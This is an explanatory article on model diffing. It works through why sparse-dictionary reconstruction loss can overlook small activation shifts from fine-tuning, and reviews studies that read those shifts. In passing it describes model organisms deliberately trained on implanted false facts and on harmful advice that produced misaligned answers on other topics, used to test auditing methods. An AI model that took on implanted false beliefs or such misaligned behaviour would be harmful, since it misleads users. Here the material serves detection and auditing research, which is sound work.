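# Why reconstruction loss ignores small fine-tuning shifts in language model activations

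## What does a sparse dictionary learn, and what does its loss reward?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. This changes the model's behavior and the vectors it computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers in model diffing compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and try to learn from those vectors what the training did. One of their tools is the sparse dictionary, a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Training adjusts the dictionary to rebuild the vectors accurately. Leaving out a change that is small relative to the vectors it modifies adds little error, so the trained dictionary may have no entry for the change, even when the change affects what the model writes.

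In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied models that illustrate the problem. They had a language model generate 40,000 documents supporting false tips about baking cakes, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then trained existing chat models on these documents as if they were extra pre-training text. This is narrow fine-tuning, because all the data concern one topic. The resulting models are called model organisms, which researchers deliberately fine-tune to have a known unusual property so that they can test methods on them.

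Suppose an analyst has the original model and the cake model, but not the documents. The analyst runs the same web pages through both models, finds that the internal vectors differ only slightly, and trains a sparse dictionary, hoping that one entry will represent the false baking advice. The small difference is an assumption of this example. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes from narrow fine-tuning in general as often small, sparse and highly localised, but Minder, Dumas and Slocum's team suspected a substantial divergence between the two models for the cake organisms built on Gemma 3 1B.

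### Activations and the shift between them

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The vector's value at one layer for one token is an activation, $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studies SmolLM2-360M, a small model in which $d$ is 960.

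The fine-tuned model has its own activation $x'$ at the same layer for the same token. The activation shift is the difference:

$$\delta = x' - x$$

Both models must read identical text, since a different word would change the activations for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Researchers often use activations from the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations.

The individual numbers in $x$ rarely have a clear meaning. A common working assumption is that models represent concepts as directions in the $d$-dimensional space. A model can then represent more than $d$ concepts, as long as only a few are present on any one token. Researchers call this superposition, and sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo it.

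### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder compares the activation with each of $D$ learned encoder vectors $w_i$ and sets negative results to zero:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

The decoder then adds up learned decoder vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ that the encoder produced:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

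A latent is one entry of this dictionary, with its activation strength and its decoder vector. The number of latents $D$ is usually much larger than the vector dimension $d$. For example, Kumar trained dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 latents on 960-dimensional vectors. The decoder bias $b$ enters every reconstruction, whatever the token, and adds nothing to the sparsity penalty.

The analyst with the cake model is looking for a dedicated latent, one whose decoder vector and firing pattern represent the fine-tuning shift and little else. Nothing in the training procedure asks for such a latent. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

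$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,S(f)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training tokens. The first term is the reconstruction loss, or mean squared error (MSE). The second, $S(f)$, grows with the use of latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much that use must reduce the error to outweigh the penalty. Without a limit on latent use, the dictionary could reconstruct activations accurately with dense combinations of latents that an analyst could not interpret.

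### Three rules for sparsity

The L1 rule charges for strength. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write it as

$$S_{L1}(f) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

so a latent that fires twice as strongly costs twice as much. The length of the decoder vector is in the formula for a practical reason. If the penalty counted $f_i$ alone, training could halve every activation strength, double every decoder vector, and cut the penalty in half with the reconstruction unchanged. Kumar's loss does count $f_i$ alone, and an implementation of that kind needs some other control on decoder length to close the loophole. L1 also has a side effect known as shrinkage. Because each unit of strength costs something, the best strength under the full loss is somewhat lower than the one that would reconstruct the activation most accurately.

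An L0 penalty, $S_{L0}(f)$, is the number of latents with $f_i > 0$, so a weak firing adds the same penalty as a strong one. This simplifies calculation, because the error that a latent removes can be compared directly with one fixed penalty. But the count changes in whole-number steps, and gradient descent needs a smooth quantity, so practical versions rely on approximations for training.

TopK replaces the penalty term with a fixed limit. For each token, it keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, where $k$ is the sparsity budget. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of $n$ tokens, keeping the $nk$ highest scores regardless of which tokens they belong to. A token with complicated content can then have more than $k$ active latents, and a simple one fewer. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues,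 2025) uses a version of BatchTopK in which the score is the activation strength multiplied by decoder length. After training, a fixed cut-off replaces the ranking, so that $k$ latents are active per token on average. The paper also adds an auxiliary loss to train latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the remaining error.

Under a quota, a latent for the cake shift can fire only if it outscores another latent, perhaps one for punctuation or for the general subject of the page, and takes its place. The size of the dictionary is a further limit under every rule, because $D$ is set before training and an entry that represents the shift cannot represent something else.

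### Variance, and why small directions count for little

Suppose every latent is off, so that only the decoder bias remains. The constant vector with the lowest mean squared error is the average activation $\mu$, and the loss that it leaves is the activation variance:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2$$

All the work of the latents consists in reducing this quantity. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) records how far they get:

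$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{V}$$

For example, if $V$ is 200 and the reconstruction loss is 50, the FVE is $1 - 50/200 = 0.75$. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same measure as the MSE relative to predicting the mean activation. Later work, such as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), still uses FVE as a standard metric.

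Squaring the error strongly affects which directions a dictionary represents. The squared length of an error vector is the sum of the squares of its components along perpendicular directions, so leaving a component of length 10 out of a reconstruction adds 100 to the squared error on that token, while leaving out one of length 1 adds only 1.

Reconstructions are never perfect, so a missing component usually joins an error that is already there. If $\varepsilon$ is that existing error and the reconstruction also omits $\delta$, the total is

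$$\lVert \varepsilon + \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 + 2\,\varepsilon\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The middle term can be positive or negative on a given token. It averages to zero when the existing error has no systematic relation to the shift, leaving the square of the shift's length. A component present on a fraction $p$ of training tokens (its firing frequency) adds $p$ times its squared length to the average loss. How much a dedicated latent can reduce the loss therefore depends on both the component's length and its firing frequency.

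Dividing by the scale of the activations helps when comparing shifts across models. The relative shift $\rho$ is the length of $\delta$, on tokens where the shift occurs, divided by $\sqrt{V}$. The squared length of the shift is then $\rho^2 V$, so if $\rho$ were 0.1, for example, it would be 1 percent of the activation variance. Some researchers divide by the length of the raw activation instead, which gives a lower figure when the mean activation $\mu$ is large, because the mean squared length of an activation is $V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

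Large vectors have an outsized influence on training. Kissane and colleagues left out the activation of the beginning-of-sequence token because its norm is typically unusually large, and they feared it might destabilise training or waste capacity.

The reconstruction loss also doesn't measure how the model uses an activation afterwards. Later layers may respond strongly to a short component and ignore a long one, but the loss weights both by squared length. Researchers can test for this after training. Kissane and colleagues replaced the true activation with its reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They did not include this measure in their dictionary's training objective.

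### Four ways to train on two models

The analyst has activations from two models and must decide what to reconstruct. The simplest choice is to train an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model alone:

$$L_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x' - \hat{x}'\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,S(f(x'))$$

Since $x' = x + \delta$, the shift is part of what this dictionary reconstructs, but it is mixed with everything the original model already represented. Training the dictionary doesn't involve the original model, but the analyst can use that model afterward, for instance by running its activations through the trained SAE and looking for latents that fire less often on them than on the fine-tuned model's activations.

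A pooled SAE trains on activations from both models, shuffled together as separate examples. With $g$ standing for the complete SAE, encoder and decoder, so that $\hat{x} = g(x)$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{pool}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - g(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x' - g(x')\rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x'))\big]$$

The two models share the SAE's latents, decoder vectors and decoder bias. The SAE receives no labels showing which model an activation came from or which two activations belong to the same token.

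A crosscoder keeps that pairing. Its encoder reads $x$ and $x'$ together and produces a single set of activation strengths, which two separate decoders then use:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x,x')\,d_i, \qquad \hat{x}' = b' + \sum_i f_i(x,x')\,d_i'$$

In the L1 form that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert x' - \hat{x}'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d_i'\rVert\big)\Big]$$

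If one model's activations are much longer than the other's, its errors dominate this sum. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore rescales the activations before training to balance the two models' contributions.

A shared latent writes to both models, and an exclusive latent writes to only one. Researchers tell them apart after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The ratio $\lVert d_i'\rVert / (\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d_i'\rVert)$ is near 0.5 for a latent that writes equally to both models, near 1 for one that writes only to the fine-tuned model, and near 0 for one that writes only to the original.

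The crosscoder resembles an SAE trained on $x$ and $x'$ stacked into one double-length vector, but its penalty differs. For a latent with decoder lengths 3 and 4, the crosscoder's penalty is 7 per unit of activation strength, while the stacked SAE's is 5, the length of the combined decoder vector. For a latent with lengths 5 and 0, both penalties are 5. Adding the lengths separately therefore penalises writing to both models relatively more, and Minder and colleagues show that this pushes one of the two decoder vectors towards zero when a latent is informative about only one model. An opposing bias favours shared latents, which can reduce error in both models at once. Kumar's crosscoder penalises activation strengths without any decoder lengths, so it does not push decoder vectors towards zero in this way.

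The diff-SAE subtracts before it trains. It is an ordinary SAE with $\delta$ as its input and its target:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - \hat{\delta}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,S(f(\delta)), \qquad \hat{\delta} = b_\delta + \sum_i f_i(\delta)\,d_i$$

A diff-SAE encodes the difference $\delta$ between the two models' activations on a token, so whatever the activations share cancels. Its encoder therefore cannot distinguish two tokens that have very different content but the same shift. The denominator of its FVE is the variance of $\delta$ instead of $V$, so its FVE is not directly comparable to a crosscoder's.

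Of the four, only the diff-SAE computes an explicit difference between the models. The SAE on fine-tuned activations never receives $x$, and the pooled SAE never receives $x$ and $x'$ as a pair. The crosscoder does receive the pair, and subtracting its two reconstructions gives an implied shift, $\hat{x}' - \hat{x}$, but its loss measures two separate errors. Those errors still contain the difference indirectly, as a rearrangement of the squares shows:

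$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert x' - \hat{x}'\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\,\lVert (x + x') - (\hat{x} + \hat{x}')\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\,\lVert \delta - (\hat{x}' - \hat{x})\rVert^2$$

The error in the sum of the activations and the error in their difference carry the same weight of one half. When fine-tuning barely moves the activations, however, the sum is close to $2x$ and the difference is a short vector, so the first term has far more error to remove. Kassem and colleagues change this balance in their Delta-Crosscoder. They keep the two reconstruction errors and add a separate loss on the difference, with its own coefficient:

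$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i' - d_i)\Big\rVert^2$$

The set $N$ contains only latents reserved for structure the models do not share, so the shared latents cannot reduce this term.

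## How large are the shifts that fine-tuning produces, and what are they like?

A dictionary gains little by representing the activation shift only if the shift is short compared with $\sqrt{V}$. There are few published measurements of its length. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 fine-tuned models, but its text gives no ratio of shift length to activation length, and its methods rescale every shift before reading it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports the angle between activations before and after fine-tuning, which gives an approximate length for the shift.

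### Shift sizes on Gemma 3 1B

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small 26-layer chat model from Google, separately on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools in a fixed format. Each run started from the original model and updated all its weights. Three runs used 2,000 training examples and the tool-calling run used 50. Chopra then passed held-out examples of the same task through both versions of the model and computed the cosine similarity $c$ between $x$ and $x'$ for each token, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

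No average fell below 0.960, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning barely disturbs the activations. But a cosine close to 1 can go with a sizeable shift. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same length, then

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

and a cosine of 0.960 means a shift 28 percent as long as the activation. The table applies this formula to the cosines at the end of training. The percentages are calculations and not Chopra's own results. Equal length is an illustrative assumption, because Chopra does not report how fine-tuning changed the lengths.

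| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 (9%) | 0.992 (13%) | 0.960 (28%) |
| GSM8K | 0.996 (9%) | 0.993 (12%) | 0.968 (25%) |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 (6%) | 0.996 (9%) | 0.980 (20%) |
| Tool calling | 0.999 (4%) | 0.995 (10%) | 0.976 (22%) |

These percentages are close to the lowest possible for these cosines. Whatever the length of $x'$, the shift must be at least $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the length of $x$. At a cosine of 0.960, this minimum is also 28 percent. A substantial change in length would make the shift longer. For example, if fine-tuning also lengthened an activation by 10 percent, a cosine of 0.996 would correspond to a shift of 14 percent instead of 9 percent.

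The shift grows with depth on every task, likely because fine-tuning changed the weights of every layer and the differences accumulate in the residual stream. On MultiNLI, it rises from 9 percent of the activation's length at layer 7 to 28 percent at layer 22. The reconstruction loss squares these values, which makes them 0.8 and 8 percent. Most of the shift appears early in training. After 400 MultiNLI examples, the cosine at layer 22 was 0.971, which corresponds to a shift of about 24 percent.

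All of these figures come from one small model run on text that resembles its training data. An analyst without the fine-tuning data would have to measure the shift on unrelated text, where its size may differ. Chopra does not compare the two.

### Two traps in the denominator

To convert the raw-length percentages in the table into the relative shift $\rho$, an analyst needs to know how much of the activations' squared length belongs to their mean. If the mean carries a fraction $m$ of it and $r$ is the ratio of shift length to raw length, then

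$$\rho^2 = \frac{r^2}{1-m}$$

Suppose the mean accounts for 60 percent of the squared activation length, leaving 40 percent for $V$, and the shift is 5 percent as long as the raw activation. The squared shift is then 0.25 percent of the squared activation length, or 0.625 percent of $V$. Chopra does not report the mean's share in Gemma 3 1B. If it were also 60 percent, the squared MultiNLI shift would be about 2 percent of $V$ at layer 7 and 20 percent at layer 22. The squared shift at layer 22 would then be about as large as the total error of a dictionary with an FVE of 0.8, so it would not be small by the standard of the loss.

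The other source of error is the first token, whose very long activation probably comes from its role as an attention sink, a position that receives attention not needed elsewhere. For example, if the first activation in a 500-token text is 30 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 64 percent of the total squared length. Including it in the average makes the shifts on ordinary tokens look smaller by a factor of about 1.7. The shift on the first token can also be very long, so including it can distort the numerator too.

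In a method that works with raw vector lengths, a few first tokens can dominate the result. Chopra's cosines largely avoid this problem because they ignore vector length and weight the tokens of a text equally.

### A small shift can change many latents

Chopra also passed both sets of activations through SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that Google trained on the original model. The SAEs stayed fixed, so any change in their latents came from the change in the activations. With the largest SAE size, 262,144 latents, the cosine similarity between the two lists of latent strengths on MultiNLI was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. The pattern was similar on the other tasks, with the lowest values at layer 22.

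These low figures show that the fixed dictionary describes the two models differently. Chopra reads them as a large hidden divergence beneath the stable raw activations, but they are poor evidence about the size of the shift. If the decoder bias that the encoder subtracts is close to the mean activation, the subtraction removes a shared component that keeps the raw cosine high. With the same illustrative 60 percent for the mean, removing it lowers a raw cosine of 0.960 to 0.90. These SAEs also set every latent below a learned threshold to zero, so a slight movement across the threshold switches a latent fully on or off. The latent cosine therefore depends on the dictionary's thresholds as well as on how far the activation moved.

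### How much of the shift is the same everywhere?

A shift can be identical on every token, or it can depend on what the model is reading. Writing $\bar\delta$ for the average shift, its mean squared length separates into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta-\bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The division matters because a decoder bias can absorb the constant part of the shift without using any latent. Chopra and the narrow fine-tuning researchers each studied one part, and neither reports the two parts' relative sizes.

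Chopra subtracted the average shift and then applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the remaining variation they account for. At layer 7, the top direction accounted for between 68 percent (GSM8K) and 89 percent (WildJailbreak) of that variation, compared with 17 to 33 percent at layer 22. The variation was small and concentrated at layer 7 but larger and more spread out at layer 22. A single latent could capture more of a shift that is concentrated in this way.

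The shift on the first token may explain some of the concentration at layer 7. In the forum discussion of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, one of the researchers recalled that a single direction dominated a similar analysis of shifts on unrelated text, mainly because the shift on the first token was so long. Chopra does not mention leaving the first token out. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100 were a first token and its shift were 20 times as long as the others. First tokens would then account for about 80 percent of the variation, so a small share of tokens could produce a figure like Chopra's.

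To test which latents the leading directions affect, Chopra moved 500 activations from the original model a typical distance along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, acts mostly on early layers, because it flipped 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence for that conclusion, because Chopra kept only the ten most frequently flipped latents for each direction that stood out, and safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines instead indicate a larger safety shift at the later layer, about 20 percent of the activation's length at layer 22 compared with 6 percent at layer 7.

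### Isolating the constant part

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures the average shift with a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The method runs 10,000 unrelated texts through the original and fine-tuned models and records the shift in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. It then averages the shifts over the texts, separately for each token position. Averaging tends to cancel the part of the shift that depends on the individual text, leaving the part common to all of them.

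They applied it to 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. These included the cake-baking tips and claims about Roman concrete, a Kansas vote on abortion, the approval of a drug, and a comment that programmers supposedly use to avoid code review. Six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which also makes models misbehave on other subjects. Another six played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

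When a reader of the forum version asked whether the shift depends on context, one of the researchers compared the average shifts at the first 256 positions in the cake organism built on Qwen3 1.7B. Only the first token's average differed notably, and the later ones roughly converged on a common direction. This is direct evidence that part of the shift is constant, although it comes from one organism.

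Averaging over many texts can reveal a constant part of the shift that contributes very little to the reconstruction loss, so finding one does not show that most of the shift is constant. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces independent variation between them by a factor of 100. If the constant part were a tenth as long as the varying part, it would be ten times as large as the remaining noise, but it would make up only about 1 percent of the squared shift.

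### Reading the average shift

The researchers used two main techniques to find out what the average shift represents. The first, Patchscope, translates an internal vector into a list of tokens. It gives the fine-tuned model a short prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, replaces the activation at the last token with the average shift, and records the tokens to which the model then assigns high probability. For the cake organism built on Gemma 3 1B, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". The second technique, steering, adds a multiple of the average shift to the activation at every token while the model writes. When steered, the same organism answered a request for a joke with what looked like the opening of a document on baking methods.

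Both techniques needed a shift that may be much stronger than the one fine-tuning produced. The researchers first scaled each average shift to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations, excluding the first three tokens because their activations have unusual lengths. For Patchscope, they then tried 30 multiples of this length, from 0.5 to 200, and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words. For steering, they searched between 0 and 100 for the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten outputs were still coherent. If the original shift were, for example, 5 percent as long as an average activation, the first step alone would multiply it by 20. The readouts therefore show what the direction of the shift represents in the model, but not what the shift does at its original length.

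The direction revealed a lot about the fine-tuning data. At the best position, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to that data, depending on the group of organisms. The researchers also gave the readouts to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained on. The agent could question the original and fine-tuned models up to five times. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant identifying the broad objective. The agent scored at least 2 on 91 percent of the organisms, compared with 39 percent for the best agent without the readouts, even though that agent could ask 50 questions.

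The broad topic was much easier to recover than the details. For an organism trained on false facts, a grade of 2 required only the rough topic. The agent with readouts reached a grade of 4 or more on 30 percent of the organisms, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them. The readouts alone supplied most of the information, since an agent that had them but could ask no questions still identified the broad objective for 82 percent of the organisms.

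The researchers also varied the layer and the fine-tuning method, again measuring how readable the shift was, not its size. On two small models, the Patchscope and related word lists became more relevant in deeper layers, while steering worked best at the middle layer. Most of the organisms were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the traces became slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, they were strong enough that relevant words appeared in a readout of the fine-tuned activation, even without the original model's activation subtracted.

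### What happens when the average shift is removed?

Readable directions need not affect what a model does at their natural strength, so the researchers tested this separately. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At every token they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average shift with the corresponding part of the original model's activation. With $u$ as the average shift scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

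$$\tilde{x}' = x' - (u\cdot\delta)\,u$$

The edit removes the shift's component along one direction and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. The researchers measured how the edit changed the model's next-token loss. They averaged the results over three of the false-fact organisms for each of three base models: Qwen3 1.7B, a Llama 3.2 model and Gemma 3 1B.

The edit made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three cases, so the constant component had been helping the models predict them. On unrelated pre-training text, the edit improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama organisms, so the component had been making those predictions worse. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and their colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Because every fine-tuning document concerns the same subject, a model can lower its training loss by always representing that subject, even where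 it is irrelevant.

Gemma 3 1B was the exception on unrelated text, where the edit made its predictions slightly worse, by about as much as edits along the comparison directions described below. The researchers attribute this to the divergence they suspected in the Gemma organisms, which would make restoring the original values along almost any direction disruptive. Chopra's high cosines for fine-tuned versions of the same model do not necessarily contradict this explanation. Chopra used at most 2,000 examples, while the false-fact organisms were trained on roughly 20 million tokens of synthetic documents, so shifts in the organisms may well be longer than those in the table.

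For comparison, the researchers repeated the edit along 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. These edits had almost no effect, except in Gemma. The comparison shows that not every edit of this kind changes the loss, but it did not control for the edit's length. The formula removes only as much as $\delta$ contains along the chosen direction, which is probably a large amount along the average shift and a small amount along an unrelated direction. The experiment therefore shows that the constant component affects predictions, but not that it affects them more than another component of equal length would.

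### Mixing in other data

If overfitting to a single subject produces the constant shift, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept all the synthetic documents and added ordinary web text in different proportions. Even one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. With two web texts per synthetic document, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text, although some relevant words still appeared in the Patchscope results for Qwen3 1.7B.

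The causal test gives better evidence of a shorter constant shift than the weaker readouts do, since both readout techniques rescale the shift. In the organisms trained with two web texts per document, removing the average shift did about half as much damage on the fine-tuning documents as in the standard organisms. These organisms had also trained for three times as many steps, which the researchers expected to make the edit more disruptive.

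Mixing sometimes weakened the intended behaviour as well. The researchers used multiple-choice questions, open questions and comparisons between a true and a false account to measure how far each organism's answers reflected its false fact. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, but the answers also reflected the false facts less. This loss was smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer synthetic documents had a similar drawback. In another experiment, blocking the five average-shift directions during training reduced the traces only modestly.

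In the organisms trained on harmful advice, however, adding unrelated chat data weakened the traces but only slightly lowered the rate of misaligned answers. That rate depended far more on whether the advice was medical, financial or sporting than on whether chat data was mixed in. A model can therefore keep much of a trained behaviour while losing much of the constant shift that came with it. The part of the change that sustains the behaviour may vary with context, or it may lie along directions that the average does not reveal.

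### Chat tuning and other broad training

Chat tuning, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, uses far more varied data than narrow fine-tuning. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear traces of the kind that narrow fine-tuning leaves. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single position in the Qwen model, but the researchers could not interpret them without the training data. Models trained on images of food, medical subjects or satellite views fell in between, with weak traces that sometimes allowed an agent to identify the subject.

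Chat tuning can move activations substantially without leaving a readable trace. The researchers also compared base models directly with false-fact organisms built on the chat versions, so that the shift included both chat tuning and the narrow training. They describe this combined shift as substantially larger than the one from narrow training alone. The agent still identified the narrow objective about as well as before, although the traces were less pronounced. A shift that points the same way on every text can therefore be easier to read in the average than a longer one that varies in direction.

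On Gemma 3 1B, the shifts from ordinary supervised fine-tuning were short in the early layer, but by layer 22 they were long enough that whether they count as small depends on what share of the mean activation they make up. Narrow fine-tuning adds a constant component, but none of these studies measured its share of the total shift. That component affects next-token prediction, though a behaviour can persist after the component weakens. We therefore have to treat the length of the shift and the fraction of tokens on which it occurs as unknowns when estimating how much a latent could reduce reconstruction loss. We cannot infer either from how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

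## How much loss can a latent for the shift save?

The length of a shift and the fraction of tokens on which it occurs are enough to set an upper limit on how much loss a dedicated latent can save. In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds a vector of length $a$ in one fixed direction on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens and changes nothing on the rest. If $v$ is the unit vector in that direction, then $\delta = a\,v$ on the shifted tokens and $\delta = 0$ on the others. Suppose also that $v$ is orthogonal to everything the other latents represent, so that they can't reconstruct any part of the shift.

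Real shifts vary from token to token, and a shift that spreads over several directions has less squared length in each. The simple case is still useful because it separates the effect of length from the effect of frequency.

The value of $p$ depends on both the fine-tuning and the dictionary's training data. Half of a pooled SAE's training examples come from the fine-tuned model, so $p = 0.5$ for a shift that fine-tuning adds to every token and $p = 0.01$ for a shift it adds to one token in 50.

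### The upper limit on the saving

Without a dedicated latent, only the decoder bias can rebuild anything along $v$. The best constant is the average, $pa$. It leaves an error of $(1-p)a$ on the shifted tokens and $pa$ on the others, so the average squared error is

$$p\,(1-p)^2a^2 + (1-p)\,p^2a^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

A dedicated latent can remove all of this error. It fires with strength $a$ on the shifted tokens and stays off elsewhere, while the bias goes back to zero along $v$. The saving is therefore at most $p(1-p)a^2$, which as a share of the activation variance is

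$$\frac{p(1-p)\,a^2}{V} = p(1-p)\,\rho^2$$

For a rare shift, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the saving is close to $pa^2$. The saving is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is a quarter of $a^2$. A latent for a shift with a $\rho$ of 0.1 can therefore save at most 0.25 percent of $V$. Above $p = 0.5$ the saving falls, reaching zero when the shift is present on every token, because the bias alone can then reconstruct it.

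Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach nearly the same result while asking how a dictionary should divide its latents among the features in its data. In their simplest case, each feature is either absent or present with length 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, and a feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A latent for feature $i$ therefore saves

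$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

They leave out the bias, which matters little when every feature is rare. Since all their features have the same length, the best dictionary of $D$ latents represents the $D$ most frequent features.

When features differ in length, the saving under an L0 penalty becomes $p_i(a_i^2 - \lambda)$, so a feature half as long as another must occur at least four times as often to save the same amount. The first condition for a dedicated latent, called the dictionary test, is that it must save more, averaged over all training tokens, than the least useful latent it would replace.

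The least useful latent may save far less loss than a typical one. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two public SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection by firing frequency, and found that the frequency fell steadily along the list. In the SAE with about 16,000 latents, frequency fell roughly as the rank to the power $-0.74$ between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. By that rule, the 10,000th latent fires about one-thirtieth as often as the 100th.

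### What each firing costs

The upper limit includes only reconstruction error, but using a latent also has a drawback that depends on the sparsity rule. The calculations below assume that the latent's decoder vector has length 1 and, at first, that the bias is zero along $v$.

Under the L1 rule, the loss on a shifted token is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

where $f$ is the latent's strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is no more than $\lambda/2$, every positive strength raises the loss, so the latent stays off. Otherwise its net saving on that token is

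$$a^2 - \Big[\big(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2 + \lambda\big(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)\Big] = \big(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2$$

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with a single feature of length 1, which the SAE reconstructs with length 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1. The net saving is 0.25. If the feature had length 0.6, the net saving would be only 0.01. Shortening the feature by 40 percent thus reduces the net saving by 96 percent, but the squared length by only 64 percent. The L1 rule therefore works against short shifts more strongly than squared error does.

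Dictionaries trained with L1 show the predicted shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept each token's active latents fixed and searched for the strengths that best reconstructed the activation. These tended to be higher than the original strengths in dictionaries trained with L1, but not in those trained with TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test. Raising the L1 dictionary's strengths by nearly a quarter on average closed 91 percent of its reconstruction gap, while the average TopK strength did not change.

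The same cutoff can remove one side of a crosscoder latent. The L1 crosscoder penalises the two decoder vectors separately, so a latent's contribution to either model disappears if it is shorter than $\lambda/2$. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. They looked for it in crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by taking latents that appeared to write only to the chat model and measuring how much of each latent's direction remained in the base model's reconstruction error. This measure should be near zero for a latent specific to the chat model. It reached about 0.5 for some latents in the L1 crosscoder but stayed close to zero in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on decoder length.

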